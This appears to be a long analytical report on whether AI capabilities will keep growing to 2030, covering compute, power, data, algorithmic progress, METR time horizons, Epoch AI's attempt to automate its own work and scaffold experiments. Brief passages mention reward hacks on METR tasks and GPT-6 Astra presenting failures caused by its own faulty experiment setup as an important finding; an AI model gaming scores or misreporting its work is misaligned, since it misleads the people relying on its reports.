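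If their share was 20% and they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as new supply, they would reach 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

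The 2024 study's conclusion about chips still looks sound. The usual unit for counting AI compute is the H100, an Nvidia chip. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed does about 2.3 × 10^21 calculations in three months, so a three-month training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations would need about 86 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029. That would be enough for the run, but one developer would need about 11% of the total, compared with about 2.5% for a frontier run in 2025.

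Chip manufacturing could still fall short. The Decoder reported that the 2024 study found the limits on chip production to be advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory. Supply was tight in early 2026, when the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%.

### Electricity

The 2024 study estimated that by 2030 a single site could supply 1–5 gigawatts (GW) for a training run, and a network of sites 2–45 GW. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has already reached about 1.1 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would pass 5 GW in about two years. The study's lower limit for single sites was therefore too low, and its upper limit may be too.

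In a later paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4–16 GW. Most of that range exceeds what the 2024 estimate allowed for one site, so developers would have to split a run across several sites, as some have begun to do. The estimate for networks of sites, 2–45 GW, was so wide that it would be hard to prove wrong. A limit at the low end would have stopped growth well before 2030, while one at the high end leaves plenty of room.

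OpenAI's plans suggest that companies expect to find the power. Its data centres had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If it reached 12 GW and used a third for training, about the share Epoch AI found across AI as a whole, it would have 4 GW for training two years before the end of the decade. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that electricity was unlikely to limit training before 2028 and that developers could probably get enough after that, for example from solar panels and batteries or their own gas generators.

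### Data

Training datasets for language models have grown by a factor of about 2.7 a year. People have published between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of text, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers might run out of new text around 2027, or at least before 2030. Images, video and audio might increase the stock of data tenfold, which would allow a little over two more years of growth at the same rate. But developers would use this data only if it improved valuable abilities as much as text does.

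Models can also generate their own training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on problems with checkable answers. The problems amounted to perhaps tens of millions of tokens, and the model produced trillions of tokens while attempting them. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were writing about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is more than a third of the lower estimate for all public text.

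A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop training compute from growing. It matters more for work that programs cannot check, because developers would need people to supply examples or judgements, and the supply of such data cannot grow as fast as compute.

### How long reinforcement learning can outgrow the total

How soon reinforcement learning would take up all training compute depends on its starting share. Suppose it uses 10% of the total and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share would rise to 25% after one year and 62.5% after two. It would reach 100% about halfway through the third year, so it could not keep growing faster than the total after that.

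Hobbs and colleagues expected developers to reach this point in 2026, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. The faster progress of 2026 does not settle the question, because pretraining gains like OpenAI's could have offset a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

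### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Algorithmic efficiency has no known ceiling, and even its current growth rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which all imply that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three or four each year. Epoch AI guesses that the factor is about ten once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Much of the gain may come from better data. For example, developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early model made this way, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

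If compute stopped growing, the pace of AI progress would depend heavily on whether gains from better algorithms continued. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most important of these gains need large amounts of compute. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several known improvements on a small language model. Three improvements that help at any scale had the same combined effect as 3.5 times as much compute. The transformer design does little for small models, but in large ones it has the same effect as 10–50 times as much compute. Josephson estimates that improvements that depend on scale in this way account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

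*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports him. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, in a run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Algorithms can therefore appear to improve every year just because developers use the same designs in larger runs. The paper attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. However, its experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, and it extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

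Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, was more optimistic about progress without more compute. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no calculations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for testing.

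The transformer shows why both can be partly right. Barnett estimates that the experiments that introduced it took 4 × 10^19 calculations, about one twelve-millionth as many as Grok 4's training run. Its full value, however, appeared only in much larger models. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the paper behind Josephson's essay. They classify an improvement by the scale at which its benefits appear, even if researchers first found it in small experiments.

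Barnett's count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, and leaves out failed experiments and many later full-scale tests. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute needed grew about 2.5 times a year. If hardware needs keep rising at their past rate, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, still a tiny part of the equivalent of about 1.7 million that OpenAI owned or rented at the end of 2025. If compute stopped growing now, the leading companies could keep finding new methods, but they would lose the gains from using old methods in ever larger runs.

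The table shows how much this matters, assuming that training compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these would multiply effective compute by twelve each year, which is 3.6 doublings.

| Growth in compute | Doublings a year if algorithmic progress does not depend on compute | If half of it does | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
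| Twofold a year | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| None | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Progress would fade gradually to the zero in the table, because researchers could still run new experiments on the chips they had. The evidence from Josephson and Barnett fits the middle column best, although neither measured how much algorithmic progress depends on compute in post-training, which has produced most of the recent improvement.

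### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

A forecast that the Government Office for Science cites assumes that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the idea that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. They then assume that algorithms improve according to

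dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model one must be a fixed multiple of the other. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, time horizons that had doubled every seven months would take fourteen.

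Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at several sizes. Time horizons rose by a factor of about 2.8 for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the pattern was similar in both families. The trend levelled off a little for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for longer tasks and higher success rates because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after compute growth slows.

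The length of the delay depends on the assumptions. Allowing for the work of human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. But if extra compute brings diminishing returns, a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. There is slight evidence of diminishing returns in the results for the largest models tested.

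Later evidence has weakened the forecast. Time horizons have been doubling about twice as fast as the trend it used, so its dates are probably too late. METR does not think that faster growth in training compute explains the acceleration at Anthropic, so the ratio between compute and time horizons is not fixed. A slowdown in compute would still delay progress, but AI assistance with research or better training methods could offset some of the delay.

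Longer construction times could cause such a slowdown even if investors stayed confident. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that investors prefer to expand in steps, waiting for results from each before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one or two years, and a new chip factory four or five. Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. On that basis, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

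There is little sign of this delay yet. The prediction of a delay was based on OpenAI's compute stock growing about 2.2 times a year, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some builders have also been much faster than usual. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip factories are harder to rush, and a company that wants one running by 2030 has to commit to it by about 2026.

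### Whether investors could pull out

Expansion on this scale depends on borrowed money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, taking OpenAI from 1.9 to 12 GW would cost about $500 billion. Its annualised revenue had only just passed $25 billion in February 2026. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in AI construction.

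Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) disagrees, at least for the near term. It found nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom, which helps supply them, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not back, which is to be repaid last.

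These deals show that lenders will finance a fast-growing AI company, but they also tie its suppliers to its success. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would lose a major customer and owe money to Anthropic's lenders. Google faces a similar risk because it makes the chips and has guaranteed some of the data centres' rent. A failure at one AI company could therefore make it harder for the others to borrow.

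The large technology companies are also stretching their finances. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The Next Web reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their capital spending.

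Signed contracts make a sudden stop before 2028 less likely, because companies would have to pay for much of the capacity anyway, but they would also make losses larger if demand fell short. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. In 2026 they bought too little, and Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than supply. As long as that continues, investors have little reason to leave. The greater danger is around 2028 to 2030, when further growth would need several trillion dollars a year and the companies could no longer rely on taking a larger share of existing chips.

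The amount of AI compute would keep growing even if spending on chips stayed flat. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power in use at the end of the year came from new chips. If companies had spent the same amount in 2026 on chips with 1.3 times the performance per dollar, the stock would have grown by almost 90%, and it would have tripled by the end of 2027. Growth would be much slower if a crash cut spending sharply.

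## Whether gains in autonomy extend to open-ended work

The best-known evidence that more compute produces more capable systems is the rapid growth of METR's time horizons, but METR measures these mainly on technical tasks that a program can score. The Government Office for Science expects AI to take on a broader range of professional work, much of which has no single right answer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

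METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2.

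METR then runs each agent six times on each of the same tasks, with a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores the results. Staff also look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the work the task's designers intended.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on tasks of any length:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%.

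GPT-5's original time horizons were 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which make k about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and its time horizon at 99% success would be about half a minute.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at two hours is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

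METR also tries to exclude work that is long only because there is a lot of it. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### From seven-month doublings to 3.6-month doublings

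Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They found that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the results much better than a straight line did, and also better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a particular date.

By the end of 2025, the original set had too few difficult tasks to test the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a larger set, introduced in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170. Of these, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The new set left the long-run trend unchanged but made recent progress look faster.

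| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 95% confidence intervals for the middle row overlap, at 129–211 days for the original tasks and 107–161 for the larger set. The first row is the same partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models.

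Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for older models make the estimated growth faster. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. A difference of a few weeks between two published doubling times may therefore reflect the choice of tasks rather than a change in the rate of progress.

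The larger set was also nearly too easy within weeks. Of its 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the resulting estimate at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because a test with few tasks beyond a model's reach cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

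METR then had to rely more on other evidence. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR supplemented this with its own tests. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, so this kind of assessment is less independent than a time horizon METR measures itself.

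In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues were again able to measure frontier models, and found the working-week time horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported. At that pace, time horizons grow tenfold each year. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. As of November 2026, METR's results showed no sign of that slowdown.

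### Clean tasks, estimated times and even odds

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR largely agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It compares them to work given to a new employee or freelance contractor who knows little about the project. Someone already familiar with the project would often finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of that person's work. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, agents also scored substantially lower when METR judged each piece of work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

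Agents seem able to handle much longer tasks when the tasks are precisely specified. In March, Cotra thought that agents already had time horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software projects, such as writing a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run). On METR's less precisely specified tasks, the best estimate was about 12 hours. Both kinds of work are programming, so agents don't have a single time horizon even within one field.

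METR responds to the criticism that its evidence is narrow by saying it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the trends are similar, fields where AI is weak are years behind software but improving at a similar rate. For example, a field where time horizons are 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach software's present level in about two years if time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, or in nearly four years if they doubled every seven months. But METR could measure these trends only where it could score the work, which excludes much of the work in dispute.

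Most of the long tasks also lack measured human times. Of the 31 in the January set, only five had been timed with people, and the rest relied on estimates. The times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. ErnestScribbler's analysis showed that a systematic error in human times could more than double or halve a time horizon without much effect on the doubling time.

METR bases task lengths only on successful attempts, which biases its time horizons downward, while critics usually suspect they are too high. If most people give up on a task and one expert finishes it in three hours, the task counts as three hours long, although it would take most people longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, time horizons rose by 28–47%. He could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would look too short, and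 METR would have underestimated both recent time horizons and their growth.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers. METR answers that time horizons at 50% and 80% have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. It does not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. If design mistakes made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could score at most 99%.

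The reply works better for long-term trends than for individual models. The 80% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was hardly longer than GPT-5's, even though its 50% time horizon was twice as long. If the latest result, a working week, is a 50% time horizon, as METR's main figures usually are, the 80% time horizon would be about seven hours using GPT-5's ratio between the two figures and under four using Opus 4.5's. Employers who need dependable work should plan around those shorter times, and around still shorter ones if mistakes are expensive.

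### METR's tests of judgement

For its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations meant for its own research, and its researchers scored them. Designing evaluations is much closer to the open-ended part of AI research than fixing code is, because a good design has to measure something that matters and avoid giving misleading results.

Press accounts agree that none of the designs was useful, but they conflict on whether any model cleared METR's bar. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal's article gives the same ratings, but its introduction says that no model cleared the bar. A model could be rated borderline above the bar without producing a useful design if the bar was rough competence, but neither account defines the bar.

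On either reading, AI systems could not yet do this work for METR, though the ratings suggest that the systems improved considerably in a year. The rating categories are too broad to calculate a doubling time from, and the last part of the improvement may be the hardest. Evaluations that are almost good enough may be of little use if a researcher has to redesign them.

Models also fell short at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that depends on human judgements about what makes an argument good. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 had also included a benchmark of conceptual reasoning, along with Sunlight, a task in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report.

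METR has only a few of these judgement tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who has long argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

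Epoch AI approached the same question by giving models its own staff's work. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, had previously tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task he tried. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a larger version of his experiment in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

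Epoch graded the results against the standards it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that a model met every requirement and Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest average, 65%. Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

A model that scores 65% can still be far from success. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 85% per requirement, that would rise to 20%, and at 95% to 60%. Real requirements are not independent, and failing one may be easy to fix, but the calculation shows how a model's average score could rise for years before Epoch could use much of its work without revision. After that, the share of usable work could increase quickly.

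The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. It could do the technical work but didn't detect the flaw in its experiment, and a manager who read only its conclusion might have believed it.

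Fable 5.1 had a similar problem with a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a crowded chart, whereas Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Epoch removed one task from the test because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the average score will understate their progress. The later round that Hong reported, with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same overall result.

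Eleven tasks at one research group are weak evidence about other workplaces, but data from inside AI companies also show a gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on work its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks. Naam, who found 12 minutes for OpenAI's work at 80% success, estimated nine minutes for Google's.

Naam's largest multiple for OpenAI, 133, exaggerates the gap between METR's own results and the 12-minute figure for work inside the company. It uses an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which comes from converting scores on another capability index. If the best models' 80% time horizon in METR's tests is really between four and seven hours, the gap is still roughly 20- to 35-fold.

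Naam addresses the objection that impossible assignments might account for some of the difference. If 15% of what employees ask for cannot be done, because the data do not exist or the request makes no sense, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% is impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. But a good employee would often notice the problem and propose something else, so part of this shortfall would still reflect weak judgement.

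### How broad the gains are

An AI system could become useful in many more occupations without being able to work for longer in any of them, so the range of work AI can do is partly a separate question from how long it can work. Some of the best evidence of broader ability is Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, which was more than double the previous version's, though the model still failed more than half of the index's freelance projects.

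AI systems have also become better at operating ordinary software, which many office jobs require. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations, the average time the AI took per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40, which is a different measure from a time horizon. An agent that can use a company's existing programs needs less custom software, but a failure rate of more than a quarter is too high for unsupervised work with customer records.

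GDPx, a newer benchmark, has 206 tasks across 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Fourteen specialist companies helped create the tasks, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall, but Kan and colleagues judged it "bad" at software engineering. The leading model can therefore be weak in the field where AI has had the most success, so it is risky to infer a model's range from one overall score.

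GDPx does not represent the whole economy. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they think frontier models will have the most impact elsewhere. They also argue that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. For those tasks, cheaper models would broaden the use of AI more than smarter ones would.

These results show that the gains extend well beyond programming and into some open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index scores and METR's ratings of evaluation designs both improved substantially. But the quality of open-ended work is still much lower, and the evidence on how fast it is improving is too thin and contradictory to support the 3.6-month doubling time found for checkable tasks.

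### Extending the trend to mid-2030

For checkable tasks, we can calculate what different rates of progress would imply. Suppose the 50% time horizon was 40 hours in late November 2026. Over the 43 months to late June 2030, it would double almost 12 times if each doubling took 3.6 months, or about six times if each took seven months.

Progress could also slow gradually. Hobbs and colleagues made each doubling take 30% longer than the one before in their slowed scenario. Under that rule, n doublings take

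T × (1.3^n − 1) ÷ 0.3 months

where T is the length of the first doubling. If T is 3.6 months, 43 = 12 × (1.3^n − 1), so 1.3^n is 4.58 and n is 5.8. The table also includes a first doubling of seven months, and a plateau in which the time horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. It assumes a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Rule | Doublings by mid-2030 | 50% time horizon | Equivalent working time |
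|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 11.9 | 158,000 hours | 79 years |
| Every doubling takes seven months | 6.1 | 2,800 hours | 1.4 years |
| First takes 3.6 months, each later one 30% longer | 5.8 | 2,200 hours | 1.1 years |
| First takes seven months, each later one 30% longer | 4.0 | 630 hours | 16 weeks |
| Plateau at twice the present level | 1 | 80 hours | 2 weeks |

The highest figure is about 2,000 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the present time horizon matters much less. ErnestScribbler considered an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change every figure by the same factor. At the current pace, that would mean reaching each task length about four months earlier or later.

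Small differences in the doubling time matter far more when doublings are fast. If doublings took four months instead of 3.6, the first answer would fall from 79 years to 34. The middle answers are less sensitive. A slowdown that starts from the present pace gives nearly the same answer as a return to the old seven-month trend, because its sixth doubling would take more than 13 months.

Under every rule except the plateau, checkable work passes the one-month mark in the Government Office for Science's middle trajectory, or about 167 working hours. That would happen in mid-2027 at the current pace and in early 2028 with seven-month doublings. The claim of greater autonomy by 2030 therefore does not depend, for checkable work, on progress continuing at its 2026 pace.

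The 79-year figure has no clear practical meaning, because nobody assigns one person a task longer than a career or could time them on it. Cotra pointed out that larger projects are usually easier to divide. It makes little sense to split a small code fix among several people, but a month-long project may have parts that people can do at the same time, and a project that takes many years of work almost always does.

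If agents could reliably finish each part of a project, they might complete projects of any size without a time horizon as long as the whole project. Some agents could plan and assign the work while others carried it out and kept detailed records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding how everything fits together. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as harder just because it contains more separate work.

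Time horizons therefore become less informative once they reach several weeks. Beyond that, success depends more on whether agents can divide a project sensibly, notice when the plan is wrong and combine the results. GPT-6 Astra failed to notice that the plan was wrong in its faulty pilot experiment, which was much shorter than a week's work.

The outlook for ordinary assignments is very different if the projection starts from Naam's 12 minutes at 80% success. One more doubling would make that 24 minutes. Doubling every seven months until mid-2030 would make it about 14 hours, or nearly two working days, and doubling every 3.6 months would make it almost 20 weeks. The last figure is hard to believe without a marked change in how well AI systems handle real work, because Naam found slow growth between June and October 2026.

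## How much a fixed model improves with better software around it

AI systems do much better on METR's tasks than on ordinary assignments, and better products might close part of that gap without better models. Researchers have tested how much products can add by changing only the software around a model, mostly on programming tasks. Some experiments found gains of more than 30 percentage points, and others found none.

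### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to put such improvements on a common scale. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and a new tool raises its score to 50%. If a model without the tool would need training compute C′ to score 50%, the gain is C′ ÷ C. A gain of 5 means the tool raises the score on that test as much as five times the training compute would.

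The 2023 paper "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds (software that organizes a model's work on a task), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It estimated how much extra training compute would have raised benchmark performance by the same amount as each improvement. Most improvements were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some methods made the model far more expensive to run.

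| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much |
| An agent that writes, tests and revises many possible programs | More than 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times as much |
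| A fine-tuned copy of the model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematical word problems | 200 times as much |

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of that growth and a 20-fold gain about 26 months. If better algorithms also triple efficiency each year, the same gains equal about 8 and 14 months of combined progress.

But these gains are narrower than the comparison suggests, because extra training compute helps with almost everything, while learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also worked from other researchers' results, and their method sometimes gave implausible answers, including a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test. Some of the improvements also weren't productisation. The gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions came from the post-training that produced OpenAI's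 InstructGPT. That post-training was cheap, but it belongs with frontier progress because it changed how the model handled nearly every request.

Developers have since trained models to think step by step without being asked. Product developers cannot get that gain again, so the large gains from 2023 are a poor guide to what they could still get from a 2026 model.

### The same model in different scaffolds

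Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source code. The minimal scaffold did not retry failed actions or check the agent's work. The fullest scaffold selected relevant context, checked each step, detected when the agent was repeating itself, and could return to an earlier state.

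Moving from the minimal scaffold to the fullest one raised GLM-5.1's success rate by 13 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's and Kimi K2.6's by 8.5 points each. Switching models within the same scaffold changed the success rate by at most 5 points, but Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so differences between them were likely to be small. The minimal scaffold was also a low starting point, since a commercial coding agent would normally retry a failed action.

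They also collected results from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Simplifying a scaffold can also improve results. The software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

Experiments that start from a competent scaffold have mostly found smaller gains. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds had made models look less capable than they were. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple loop, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in a scaffold that proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. When METR resampled the results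 many times, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Those products may still help people more than METR's scaffolds would, because their makers designed them for users who check in as the agent works. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though no user was present.

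*SWE-Serve* (2026) also compared the companies' products with a basic scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on tasks involving software that runs AI models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) did the same with two models and 50 tasks that agents complete by typing commands.

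| Experiment | Models | Change of scaffold | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 | From a minimal scaffold to a full one | Up 13, 8.5 and 8.5 points |
| *SWE-Serve* | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 | From mini-SWE-agent to Codex or Claude Code | Down 1.9 and 5.7 points |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Inkling | Best of three compared with worst | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points |
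| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.5 | Best of three compared with worst | 2 and 8 points |

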